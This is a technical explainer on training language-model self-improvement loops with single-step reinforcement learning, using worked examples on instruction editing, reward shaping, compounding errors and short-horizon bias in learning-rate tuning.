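# Training multi-step self-improvement loops with single-step reinforcement learning

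## Self-improvement loops and the cost of training them whole

In a self-improvement loop, a language model repeatedly revises something, which may be an answer, a set of written instructions, a program, or the weights of a model. Each revision starts from the result of the previous one, with feedback on how that result did. Developers build these loops because a trained model otherwise doesn't improve with use. It handles its thousandth question about a database no better than its first. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what works, seems like the natural way to make a model good at revising. But training on a whole loop of 25 revisions is slow and expensive, so many research groups train on single revisions and then let the trained model run for many. Most of the evidence on this shortcut dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from small models.

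### One run of a loop

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Evolve*, set up a loop around text-to-SQL, a task in which a model turns a question in English into a query that a database can execute. The first instructions tell the model only to return one valid query between two answer tags. The model answers ten questions about a single database. A model then reads a summary showing each question, the output, the correct answer and whether the output was right, and rewrites the instructions. Ten more questions about the same database follow under the new instructions. Each cycle of running, scoring and revising is a round, and the test runs last 25 rounds.

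The best instructions from one of these runs fill most of a page and read like notes on past mistakes with a particular database. They include warnings that SQLite, the database software in use, has no YEAR function and that the columns for a post's owner and last editor are easy to confuse. They also include advice to use a subquery to find a minimum or maximum.

In the loop, a solver answers the questions and an editor writes the revisions. One model can do both jobs, or two models can split them. A loop also needs a selection rule for choosing which revision the next round starts from. The simplest rule always continues from the latest revision, but it is fragile. On one database, Chen and colleagues saw accuracy fall from 56% to below 30% after a series of bad edits and never recover.

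Ten questions are too few to tell good instructions from lucky ones. So after each rewrite, the solver also attempts a fixed set of 50 problems eight times, and its average accuracy becomes the instructions' score. Because the same 50 problems are used to pick the best of the 25 versions, the result is not strictly a held-out score, which would come from problems used neither for feedback nor for choosing among revisions.

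### What a loop can revise

Some loops revise a single answer, and any gains apply only to that problem. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) give a model its previous attempt at a task, such as a competition mathematics problem or a piece of machine-learning code, sometimes with an error trace, and allow it up to K further attempts.

Revised instructions carry over to questions the solver has not yet seen, and so does a revised program. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) have an editor rewrite the harness, the program around a model that determines what the model reads, when it runs and which tools it can call. For example, an edit might add a check on the answer and a retry if the check fails. The editor can change more with code than with prose, but it can also fail in more ways,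 since a bad edit can stop the harness from running.

Other loops change the model's weights by training on recent experience between rounds. *Meta-TTL* (2026), a paper on agents that learn over repeated attempts at a task, notes that weights and prompt together determine how a model acts, and that a loop can modify either one. Changing the weights requires computing gradients while the system is in use and can make the model forget things it knew. Chen and colleagues give both as reasons for editing text instead.

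The survey by Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, divides the field more finely, into changes to the model, its context, its tools and its architecture, but writes all of them as one update rule:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Here $\Pi_j$ is the current system, $\tau_j$ is the record of what it did, $r_j$ is the feedback, and $f$ is the procedure that produces the next system. In many loops $f$ is a fixed prompt to an off-the-shelf model, whereas training the editor means training $f$.

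### Reinforcement learning in the terms of the loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state.

The database run has the same structure. The state consists of the current instructions and the summary of the last ten questions. The action is the whole rewritten text, regardless of length, and the reward is the accuracy that the new instructions produce on the scoring problems. The policy is the editor. A policy assigns probabilities to actions, which suits a language model because the same prompt can yield a different revision each time. The horizon, written $T$, is the number of actions before the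 episode ends, here 25. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ rounds ahead by $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point of accuracy ten rounds later counts for about a third of a point now.

Policy gradient methods train the editor by trial. The editor writes some revisions, each one earns a reward, and the training step shifts the weights so that well-rewarded revisions become more probable. In the plainest version the gradient is

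$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t G_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of rewards from round $t$ onward and the second factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$.

This estimate is noisy. If every rewrite of some decent instructions scores between 0.55 and 0.65, all the rewards are positive, so each update raises the probability of the sampled rewrite, good or bad, and learning depends on small differences between these increases. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the usual reward from that state. The result, called the advantage, measures how much better an action did than actions from that state usually do. Because the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient.

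Where does the baseline come from? Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older standard method, trains a second network to predict it, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced a cheaper alternative called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of outputs from the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline:

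$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four rewrites of the same instructions score 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training then makes the last rewrite more likely and the first less likely, and a clipping rule limits how far one batch can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question.

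GRPO requires all members of a group to start from the same place. This is easy with a single revision, because one can give the editor the same instructions and the same summary eight times. But eight whole loops started from one seed have already diverged after the first round. By round 17 they have eight different sets of instructions and eight different histories, so the only fair comparison is between whole loops.

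Ordinary language model training avoids this difficulty because, as Lambert points out, its horizon is usually one step. The model answers a prompt from a dataset, and the answer doesn't affect the next prompt. In a self-improvement loop, the answer is part of the next prompt.

### Two ways to score a whole loop

A training goal defined over all the rounds is a trajectory objective, and it comes in two forms. Write $c_t$ for the instructions, program or answer after $t$ rounds and $R(c_t)$ for its score. The final-score form, which Zhang and colleagues state for harnesses, is to maximize

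$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(c_T)\big]$$

and the sum-of-scores form, which Chen and colleagues state for instructions, is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(c_t)\Big].$$

The sum of a loop's scores and its final score can rank two loops differently. If one loop's accuracy goes 50, 70, 70, 70 and another's goes 50, 40, 55, 80, the first has the larger sum, 260 against 225, but the second ends ten points higher. The sum is the right measure for a system that serves users while it improves, because every bad round affects them. If only the last version ships, the dip to 40 is harmless and only the final score matters.

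Reported results often follow neither form exactly. Chen and colleagues report the best score from any of the 25 rounds. *AREX-2* (2026), a paper on agents that work at one task for many rounds, also tracks the best score so far. It approximates the total improvement as the average gain per round times the number of rounds in which the gain is still noticeable. Training on single revisions directly targets the gain per round, but its effect on the number of rounds with a noticeable gain is much less obvious.

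### What training on whole loops costs

We can treat the 25-round database run as a training sample. Each round has ten feedback questions and 50 scoring problems, and for simplicity we assume one answer to each problem.

| Training sample | Revisions written | Feedback answers | Scoring answers | Solver answers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 25 rounds, scored only at the end | 25 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
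| 25 rounds, scored every round | 25 | 250 | 1,250 | 1,500 |

GRPO needs a group of samples, which can be single revisions or whole loops. Eight single revisions can share the same ten feedback answers, so they need 410 solver answers in total. Eight whole loops with scoring in every round need nearly 12,000. A single loop needs more than 10,000 if it averages eight answers per scoring problem, as Chen and colleagues do in their test runs.

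The count slightly overstates the disadvantage of whole loops, because a 25-round loop also yields 25 revisions to learn from. If every round is scored, each revision requires 60 solver answers, the same as in single-step training. The number of solver answers is therefore not a strong reason to avoid whole loops. Time and the quality of the learning signal are bigger problems.

Training a whole loop takes longer because its rounds must run in order. The solver cannot use the second set of instructions until the editor has written it, and the editor cannot write it until the solver has finished with the first. Independent revisions can all run in parallel. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, measured the difference while training agents on games and web shopping. They compared groups of eight sequences, each with three successive attempts,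 against groups of 24 independent attempts, so that both methods used the same amount of data per update. The sequential version took about twice as long to train, even though a loop of three attempts is short.

The waiting happens during rollout, the generation of samples, which is already the slowest part of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier measurements in which rollout took between roughly 70% and over 90% of each training step. In the paper's own runs, which had shorter responses, it took 49% to 58%. One experiment in *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software over many turns. Rollout took 81.8% of the total time, even with four times as many processors as the weight updates had.

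Varying the length of the loop helps only somewhat. Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach consider training with a random number of steps up to a maximum K, and estimate that this increases inference compute by a factor of (K+1)/2 on average, or 13 for K = 25. Developers also have to choose K before training starts, with little information to guide them.

The final-score form also gives a noisy training signal, because 25 revisions produce only one number. Even if each revision shifts the final score by an independent random amount of similar size, any single revision accounts for only one twenty-fifth of the variation in its reward, and the other 24 contribute noise. Measurement adds more noise, because an accuracy based on one answer to each of 50 problems has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. If all the loops in a group end on the same score, every advantage in the formula is zero.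 Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate, since it uses its full generation budget but contributes nothing to training.

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which action deserves the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, describes agent runs of 10 to more than 100 turns in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. The collapsed database loop would pose the same problem as training data, because a final accuracy below 30% would penalize the edits that did the damage and any sound ones equally. Scoring every round partly solves this, because a revision at round 20 is then judged only by the scores that come after it, but the first revision is still judged by the scores of all later rounds.

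The benefit of this effort is that a reward over the whole loop can credit an early revision for results that appear only later, even if that revision lowers the score at first. *AREX-2* selects its training examples with this in mind. It keeps runs with a high final score even when some of their rounds failed, on the grounds that filtering round by round would remove the examples that teach a model to carry on after a setback.

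Many systems do not credit a revision for its effect on the final score. Zhang and colleagues define the objective as the final score but train on the immediate score of each revision as a proxy. The trained editor then runs for five or ten rounds in a row, revising programs it has already rewritten. Does a model trained only on single revisions still improve its material when applied many times?

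## How the loop is reduced to one step, and what that assumes

If each revision earns an improvement reward, defined as the score after the revision minus the score before it, the rewards in a loop add up to the loop's total gain. The case for training on single revisions starts from this fact. But training an editor to make each revision as good as possible is guaranteed to produce the best loops only under further assumptions, which some existing systems violate.

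### Two identities

Let $d_t = R(c_t) - R(c_{t-1})$ be the improvement in round $t$. In the sum of these improvements, every intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t = R(c_T) - R(c_0).$$

The editor can't affect the starting score, so maximizing the total improvement is the same as maximizing the final score. *Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this equivalence to train a model that fixes software bugs by rewriting its own patches over several iterations. Rewarding the improvement in each iteration, instead of giving a single reward at the end, provides feedback throughout and changes the total reward only by a constant.

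The sum of scores has a similar identity. An improvement in round $k$ raises the score of that round and of every later one, which makes $T-k+1$ rounds in all:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(c_t) = (T+1)\,R(c_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{T} (T-k+1)\, d_k.$$

In a 25-round loop, a point gained in the first round therefore counts 25 times, and one gained in the last round counts once. For the loop with accuracies of 50, 40, 55 and 80, the formula gives 4 × 50 − 3 × 10 + 2 × 15 + 25 = 225, the same as adding the four accuracies directly.

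Both identities hold for any loop, including one whose revisions interfere with each other. The loss comes in the next step. Under the final-score objective, the revision in round $k$ deserves credit for

$$d_k + \mathbb{E}\big[d_{k+1} + \dots + d_T \mid c_k\big],$$

and one-step training keeps only $d_k$. Chen and colleagues make this cut by setting $T = 1$ in the sum-of-scores objective. The editor sees some instructions and their results, writes one revision, collects its reward, and the episode ends. This turns the loop into a contextual bandit, a problem with one action per situation in which actions do not affect later situations. Zeng and colleagues keep the final score as their stated goal but maximize the improvement in each iteration separately. Both groups leave training on full trajectories to future work.

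Dropping the later terms is harmless if they are the same for every revision the editor might write from a given state, because the revisions then keep the same ranking. Rewarding improvement instead of the new score doesn't remove the need for this assumption. From a given state, the two rewards differ by a constant, so they favor the same revision.

### An edit that pays off later

Suppose some instructions score 0.50 and the editor can make one of two edits. Edit A adds a warning about a common mistake. Edit B reorganizes the instructions, which confuses the solver at first but gives the next revision more to build on.

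| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | First improvement | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.10 | 1.72 |
| Edit B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.75 |

The one-step objective picks A. If the improvement is also used as the advantage, training makes edits like B less likely. Both trajectory objectives pick B, which has a final score 18 points higher than A's but a sum of scores only slightly higher.

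The choice between A and B depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, the weight given to the second improvement relative to the first. A is worth $0.10 + 0.02\gamma$ and B is worth $-0.05 + 0.35\gamma$, so B is better when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.15/0.33, or about 0.45. One-step training corresponds to $\gamma = 0$ and the final-score objective to $\gamma = 1$. Discounting the scores instead of the improvements would raise the threshold to about 0.83.

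B's advantage also depends on which editor writes the second revision. If the editor could not finish what B started and reached only 0.55, A would be the right choice. So the value of a revision can change during training as the editor changes. The same kind of bias affects the tuning of learning rates. Researchers can use the noisy quadratic model, a simplified model of noisy training, to calculate how much looking only a few steps ahead hurts the result.

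### Reward shaping and the full return

To justify the improvement reward, Zeng and colleagues cite a classic result on reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Such rewards can easily change what the learner does. Klassen's (2016) slides on the result, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point, collecting the reward each time it rode towards the goal.

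Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this problem. Assign each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the learner

$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, a full circle ends at the potential where it began, so its extra rewards sum to zero. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with these rewards is also optimal without them, and vice versa. If $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, shaping changes it to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The change is the same for every action, so the best action stays the best.

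The improvement reward has exactly this form. The original reward is the final score, the potential is the current score, and $\gamma = 1$. The potential becomes zero once the loop has ended, as the theorem requires. The shaped reward in every round, including the last, is then $R(c_t) - R(c_{t-1})$.

But $Q$ accounts for all the remaining rounds. The theorem guarantees that an editor trained on the total of its improvements has the same optimal behavior as one trained on the final score. It does not apply to an editor that maximizes each improvement separately. In the example, the shaped $Q$ values of 0.12 for A and 0.30 for B correctly favor B, while the immediate rewards of +0.10 for A and −0.05 for B favor A.

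One-step training would be exact if the potential $\Phi(s)$ equaled the best total reward obtainable from $s$. Klassen notes that the shaped problem then has an optimal value of zero everywhere. The action with the highest immediate shaped reward is therefore optimal. One-step training in effect uses the current score as an estimate of that ideal potential. The estimate is poor for B, whose current score is 0.45 and whose eventual score is 0.80.

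### What the reduction assumes

One assumption is stationarity, meaning that the same editing rule and the same scoring function serve every round. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyze a loop with this property. In each round a model answers questions, keeps its correct answers and trains on them. Their guarantee for the expected score $V_t$ after $t$ rounds applies one fixed function $F$ over and over:

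$$V_t \ge F(F(\cdots F(V_0))).$$

$F$ is increasing because a better model gets more answers right and so has more data to train on. A higher score now therefore means a higher guaranteed score later. For starting scores within a certain range, the guarantee rises each round until it levels off. Greedy steps don't harm the guarantee in a loop like this, because the guarantee for later rounds depends only on the current score. The A/B example works only if the state has some other property that the score doesn't reflect.

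But the editing rule is not always fixed. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) describes earlier systems as changing the skill, a file of reusable procedures, but not the procedure for improving it. Its own system revises that procedure too, on a slower schedule. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports agents that modified their own code to measure their performance and to accumulate knowledge across generations. Such an edit might make every later edit better without raising the current score.

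The scoring can also change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent provides an early signal before the full benchmark runs and evolves together with the coding agent. A more ordinary case is a loop that measures each round's improvement on fresh problems, so the score after round 3 and the score before round 4 come from different tests and no longer cancel when the improvements are added up. Chen and colleagues avoid this by scoring on a fixed set of problems. The original shaping theorem also assumes a fixed potential. *Reward Shaping*, a set of online notes, credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending it to changing potentials in 2012.

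Independence is a stronger assumption. It means that a revision does not change how much later revisions can gain. It fails mildly whenever two revisions fix the same mistake, since the second then gains nothing. That alone need not mislead the editor, because the ranking of two revisions reverses only when the one with the smaller immediate gain more than makes up the difference through later gains. This happens with A and B, which differ by 0.15 in immediate gains and by 0.33 in later gains.

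In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested how well a coding agent's benchmark score predicts the best score among its descendants. They studied two systems whose agents rewrite their own code, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent. Both systems favor high-scoring agents when choosing which one to modify next, which Wang and colleagues call "overly greedy". The correlations, weighted by the number of evaluations behind each score, ranged from 0.27 to 0.44 across the two systems and two coding benchmarks. An estimate that pooled results from an agent's descendants, leaving out the branch that contained the best one, had correlations of 0.63 and 0.78.

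These correlations are weaker evidence against independence than they appear. Scores based on few tasks are noisy, and noise would lower the correlation even if every agent had the same prospects for improvement. Pooled results from many descendants are less noisy, which may partly explain why they predict better. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analyzed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found no sign that higher-scoring agents gained more or less from an edit. The estimated slope was slightly negative, with a confidence interval that just included zero. That result concerns scores, though, and agents with the same score can still differ in how easy they are to improve.

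Training must also cover the states that the loop will reach. An editor trained only on the initial instructions has never seen a page of its own earlier notes, some of them wrong. An analysis by He gives an example of what can happen, although the editor there had no special training. In one run, the initial agent edited all of its descendants, so the editor never changed, yet the share of attempts that produced a working agent fell from 42% in the first half of the run to 23% in the second. In the run where agents edited themselves, the share rose from 43% to 55%. There was only one run of each kind on this benchmark, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the pattern was similar in He's pooled results from two benchmarks.

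Finally, Zeng and colleagues assume that from any patch there is a path to higher-scoring patches along which the score never falls. They then define a myopic policy, which always moves to the patch with the largest immediate improvement, and prove that its score never goes down. The proof is short because the policy can always keep the current patch, which leaves the score unchanged. It also assumes that the policy always finds the best revision, whereas a trained model samples its revisions and can lower the score.

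A loop whose score never falls can still get stuck before it reaches a correct program. If a repair needs both a new function and a changed call to it, and either change alone breaks the program, a greedy editor that makes one change at a time will make neither. Allowing both changes in one revision avoids this. Some work on program repair assumes one-step recoverability, meaning that a correct program is always reachable in one revision.

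When the loop uses a selection rule, the telescoping identity still holds along the line of revisions from the starting version to the returned one, but the rule determines which revisions are on that line. In a Darwin Gödel Machine run where each working agent replaced its parent, He found that edits changed the score by 0.1 points on average, and the best score in 80 iterations rose only from 0.20 to 0.233. With an archive of earlier agents to choose from, the best score reached 0.50. In simulations where edits had no effect on average, He could reproduce both outcomes, although this doesn't rule out other explanations.

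A wide spread of outcomes becomes useful when the loop can discard bad edits. Suppose one kind of edit gains or loses ten points with equal probability and another always gains one point. With selection, the risky kind gains five points per attempt on average. The safe kind still scores higher on the one-step objective, because that objective includes the losses that selection would have removed.

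### Four training set-ups

Methods that reward revisions differ in where the revisions start and in how far ahead the credit reaches.

| Set-up | Where training revisions start | What a revision gets credit for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the initial state | The original instructions, program or answer | Its own improvement | Later states and later effects |
| One step from reached states | Versions saved from earlier loops | Its own improvement | Later effects, and states that only the newly trained editor would reach |
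| Revision sequences with immediate rewards | The editor's own previous revision | Its own improvement | Later effects |
| Credit across rounds | The editor's own previous revision | Its own improvement and later ones | Nothing within the training horizon, but the signal is noisier |

Chen and colleagues run loops in advance, save the versions these produce, and sample starting points from them during training. Zeng and colleagues do much the same with patches written by earlier versions of their model.

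When an editor trains on revision sequences with immediate rewards, the policy gradient weights each revision by $d_t$ alone, so the editor learns nothing about how the revision affected later rounds. This setup is easy to mistake for training on the whole loop because the editor works through several rounds and gets a reward in each. The editor would see the instructions that edit B produces only when it happened to sample B, and it would credit the jump to 0.80 entirely to the second revision. Assigning credit across rounds changes the weight to $d_t + \gamma d_{t+1} + \gamma^2 d_{t+2} + \dots$, so B gets part of the credit for the jump.

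### How errors compound

The performance difference lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, separates the problem of unfamiliar states from that of ignored later effects. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of an old editor $\pi$ over $T$ rounds, and let $\pi'$ be a new editor. Then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_t^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_t^{\pi}(s, a)\big].$$

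Here $\rho_t^{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new editor reaches by round $t$. The advantage $A_t^{\pi}(s,a)$ measures how much better it is to make revision $a$ now and leave the remaining rounds to the old editor than to let the old editor handle this round too. The proof is another telescoping sum. The new editor handles the first $t$ rounds and the old editor handles the rest, and we add up the differences from moving the handover one round at a time.

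Predicting the gain over a whole loop requires the states that the new editor reaches and advantages that include later rounds. One-step training from the initial state has neither. Starting from states reached during the loop brings the training states closer to those the new editor reaches, but the advantages still cover only one round.

The best-known bounds on how much performance is lost by training on the wrong states come from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the learner's actions influence the inputs it sees next, which violates the usual assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ in states the expert visits. A mistake can take it to states it has never seen,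 where it may go wrong in every remaining step. In a task of $T$ steps, the first mistake can happen at any step and lead to mistakes in up to $T$ steps, so the extra loss can reach $T^2\varepsilon$.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes does grow this way. Each prediction builds on the previous one, so an error makes the following predictions wrong until another error cancels it. With a 1% error rate over 25 steps, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 2.8 expected mistakes, compared with 0.25 if errors did not carry over.

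If the learner instead has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, but when a mistake is permanent, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound again quadratic in $T$.

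The lemma gives a similar bound for self-improvement loops, although the bounds above do not transfer directly because these loops have no expert to copy. Suppose that from any state, the gains still achievable after two different revisions differ by at most $\eta$. Then an editor that always picks the revision with the largest expected immediate improvement loses at most $\eta$ in each round except the last, compared with the best possible editor, so its final score is at most $(T-1)\eta$ lower. In the A/B example, $\eta$ is 0.33 and the actual loss is 0.18. If $\eta$ grows with the number of rounds left, the bound grows with $T^2$. Since accuracy can't fall by more than 100 points, the bound is useful for the final score only when $\eta$ is small or the loop is short.

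Ross and colleagues address the problem of unfamiliar states with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner runs, the expert supplies the right action for every state it visited, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. Repeating this gradually fills the training set with states that the learner reaches on its own. A self-improvement loop has no expert to supply the right revision, but its scoring function can score any revision from any state. Training on saved versions from earlier loops applies the same idea. However, DAgger keeps collecting new states as the learner changes, while a set of states collected once reflects the editor that produced them.

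The harm from a single mistake corresponds to $u$, and the selection rule can reduce it. If the loop can return to an earlier version, a bad edit may waste only the round that produced it, provided the scores are accurate enough to show that the edit was bad.

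## Short-horizon bias in tuning learning rates

The harm from rewarding only the next step is easiest to see in the tuning of learning rates, because a simplified model allows an exact calculation. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) did this calculation in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, well before the current research on language models that edit instructions and programs.

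A neural network is trained in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss (a measure of error) on a random batch of examples and moves the weights against it. The learning rate sets the size of the move. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the weights bounce around or diverge. An automatic tuner can simulate some steps ahead and adjust the rate to lower the loss at the end of the simulation. But tuning can take thousands of simulations, so each one has to be far shorter than the real training run, typically about 100 steps in 2018. Wu and colleagues found that rates tuned this way are much too small for a long run, and they named the error short-horizon bias.

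In learning-rate tuning, the weights are what the self-improvement loop revises, each training step is a round, and the tuner's action is the learning rate it chooses.

### The noisy quadratic model

The model treats the loss as a bowl that curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Each batch shows the bowl with the right curvature but with its lowest point shifted at random. Let $h_i$ be the curvature in direction $i$, $\sigma_i^2$ the variance of the shift, and $A_i$ the expected squared distance from the true lowest point. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ changes this distance to

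$$A_i' = (1-\alpha h_i)^2 A_i + \alpha^2 h_i^2 \sigma_i^2,$$

and the direction contributes $\tfrac{1}{2} h_i A_i$ to the loss, apart from a constant that no choice of rate can remove.

The first term is progress and the second is noise. In a steep direction, a high learning rate removes the existing distance to the minimum almost at once, but every new batch then pushes the weights away from it again. Only lowering the rate reduces this noise. In a flat direction, the noise hardly matters, and progress is slow and roughly proportional to the rate. Since one rate applies to all directions, lowering it immediately reduces the loss along the steep directions but slows progress along the flat ones for as long as the rate stays low.

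The greedy rate, which minimizes the expected loss after the next step, is

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\sum_i h_i^2 A_i}{\sum_i h_i^3 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)}.$$

With only one direction, this choice is also best in the long run. Substituting it into the update gives $1/A' = 1/A + 1/\sigma^2$, so each step adds the same amount to $1/A$, and a smaller distance now always means a smaller distance later. The same holds for many directions if they all have the same curvature and noise. Greedy choices are also optimal without noise, provided the tuner also sets momentum (the share of the previous move that carries over into the next). The bias therefore arises only with both noise and unequal curvature, which are usually present when training a neural network.

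### An example with two directions

Suppose the steep direction has curvature 1 and initially contributes 5 to the loss, while the flat direction has curvature 0.1 and initially contributes 10. For simplicity, only the steep direction is noisy, with $\sigma^2 = 10$. A step then changes the steep loss $s$ to $(1-\alpha)^2 s + 5\alpha^2$ and the flat loss $f$ to $(1-0.1\alpha)^2 f$.

The table compares the greedy schedule with a patient one that keeps the rate at 1 for 15 steps and then uses 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6. The patient schedule uses round numbers and isn't the best possible.

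| After step | Greedy rate | Greedy loss: steep + flat | Greedy total | Patient rate | Patient loss: steep + flat | Patient total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5.00 + 10.00 | 15.00 | – | 5.00 + 10.00 | 15.00 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 2.59 + 8.85 | 11.44 | 1.00 | 5.00 + 8.10 | 13.10 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 1.03 + 6.56 | 7.59 | 1.00 | 5.00 + 3.49 | 8.49 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.68 + 5.12 | 5.80 | 1.00 | 5.00 + 1.22 | 6.22 |
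| 15 | 0.18 | 0.53 + 4.22 | 4.75 | 1.00 | 5.00 + 0.42 | 5.42 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.45 + 3.59 | 4.03 | 0.17 | 0.83 + 0.32 | 1.15 |

The greedy schedule has the lower loss after each of the first 15 steps, so a comparison over any horizon up to 15 steps would favor it. The patient schedule overtakes it as soon as the patient schedule cuts its learning rate, and by step 20 the patient schedule's loss is less than a third of the greedy schedule's.

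The independence assumption fails here because the current learning rate affects how much loss remains in the flat direction, and so how much a later cut in the rate can gain. Between steps 15 and 20, the patient schedule gains 4.3 and the greedy one gains 0.7, although the greedy one had the better score at step 15. Stationarity holds, since the bowl, the noise and the scoring stay the same throughout. Unfamiliar states aren't the problem either, because the greedy rate is exactly right for one step at whatever point the run has reached.

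Scoring learning rates differently can partly correct short-horizon bias. Wu and colleagues compared fixed learning rates by the loss after a given number of steps, which favored small rates. When they continued each run for 50 more steps with a decaying rate before measuring the loss, larger rates did better. The extra steps remove the noise that hides progress in the flat directions, so the score is closer to the ideal potential from reward shaping.

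The effect is much larger in a harder version of the problem. With 1,000 directions and 250 steps, the greedy schedule ended at a loss of 63.86, compared with 4.25 for a schedule optimized for the final loss. The best fixed rate and momentum found reached 42.19, so re-tuning at every step did worse than not adapting at all. The optimized schedule kept its rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. It also needed an upper limit on the rate, because without one the loss grew very large before falling to a good final value.

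### Tests on neural networks

Real networks are not quadratic, so Wu and colleagues also tuned the training of a small network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The schedule had the form

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha_0}{(1 + t/5000)^{\beta}},$$

and the tuner chose the initial rate $\alpha_0$ and the decay exponent $\beta$ to minimize the loss after 100, 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 steps. They gave the tuner far more computation than would be practical, so that a bad result would reflect the goal and not a failure to reach it. The exponents chosen for 100 and 20,000 steps differed by more than a factor of 100. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than 1,000 times higher than the one tuned for the full length. The differences in classification error were smaller, though the 100-step schedule still left the network badly undertrained.

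The shape of the schedule explains part of this gap. Halving the rate within 100 steps requires a $\beta$ of about 35. With that $\beta$, the rate has fallen by a factor of $4^{35}$ at step 15,000, so learning stops.

A second experiment avoided this problem by having the tuner adjust the learning rate and momentum throughout training, simulating five steps ahead from the network's current weights. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the learning rate quickly fell to very low values from every starting point, and training did far worse than with a fixed rate chosen by hand. When all five simulated steps used the same batch, which removes the noise from the simulation, the tuner instead chose very high rates and training became unstable.

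Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, found the same bias in a setting closer to training an editor on saved versions from earlier loops. They cut a run of 10,000 steps into segments and tuned the learning rate on each segment in turn, so the tuning covered late states as well as early ones. With short segments, the rate still moved away from a nearly optimal starting value, and the sum of the segments' gradients tended to point the opposite way from the gradient for the whole run. Covering the later states did not help, because each segment's gradient left out that segment's effect on the next one.

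### Remedies in learned optimizers

Much of the later work concerns learned optimizers, small neural networks that replace a hand-written rule for updating weights. Training them over more steps should reduce the bias, but it is difficult because small changes early in a long run can lead to completely different final weights, and the gradients can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Metz and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over random perturbations of the optimizer's parameters, which allowed them to train over 10,000 steps.

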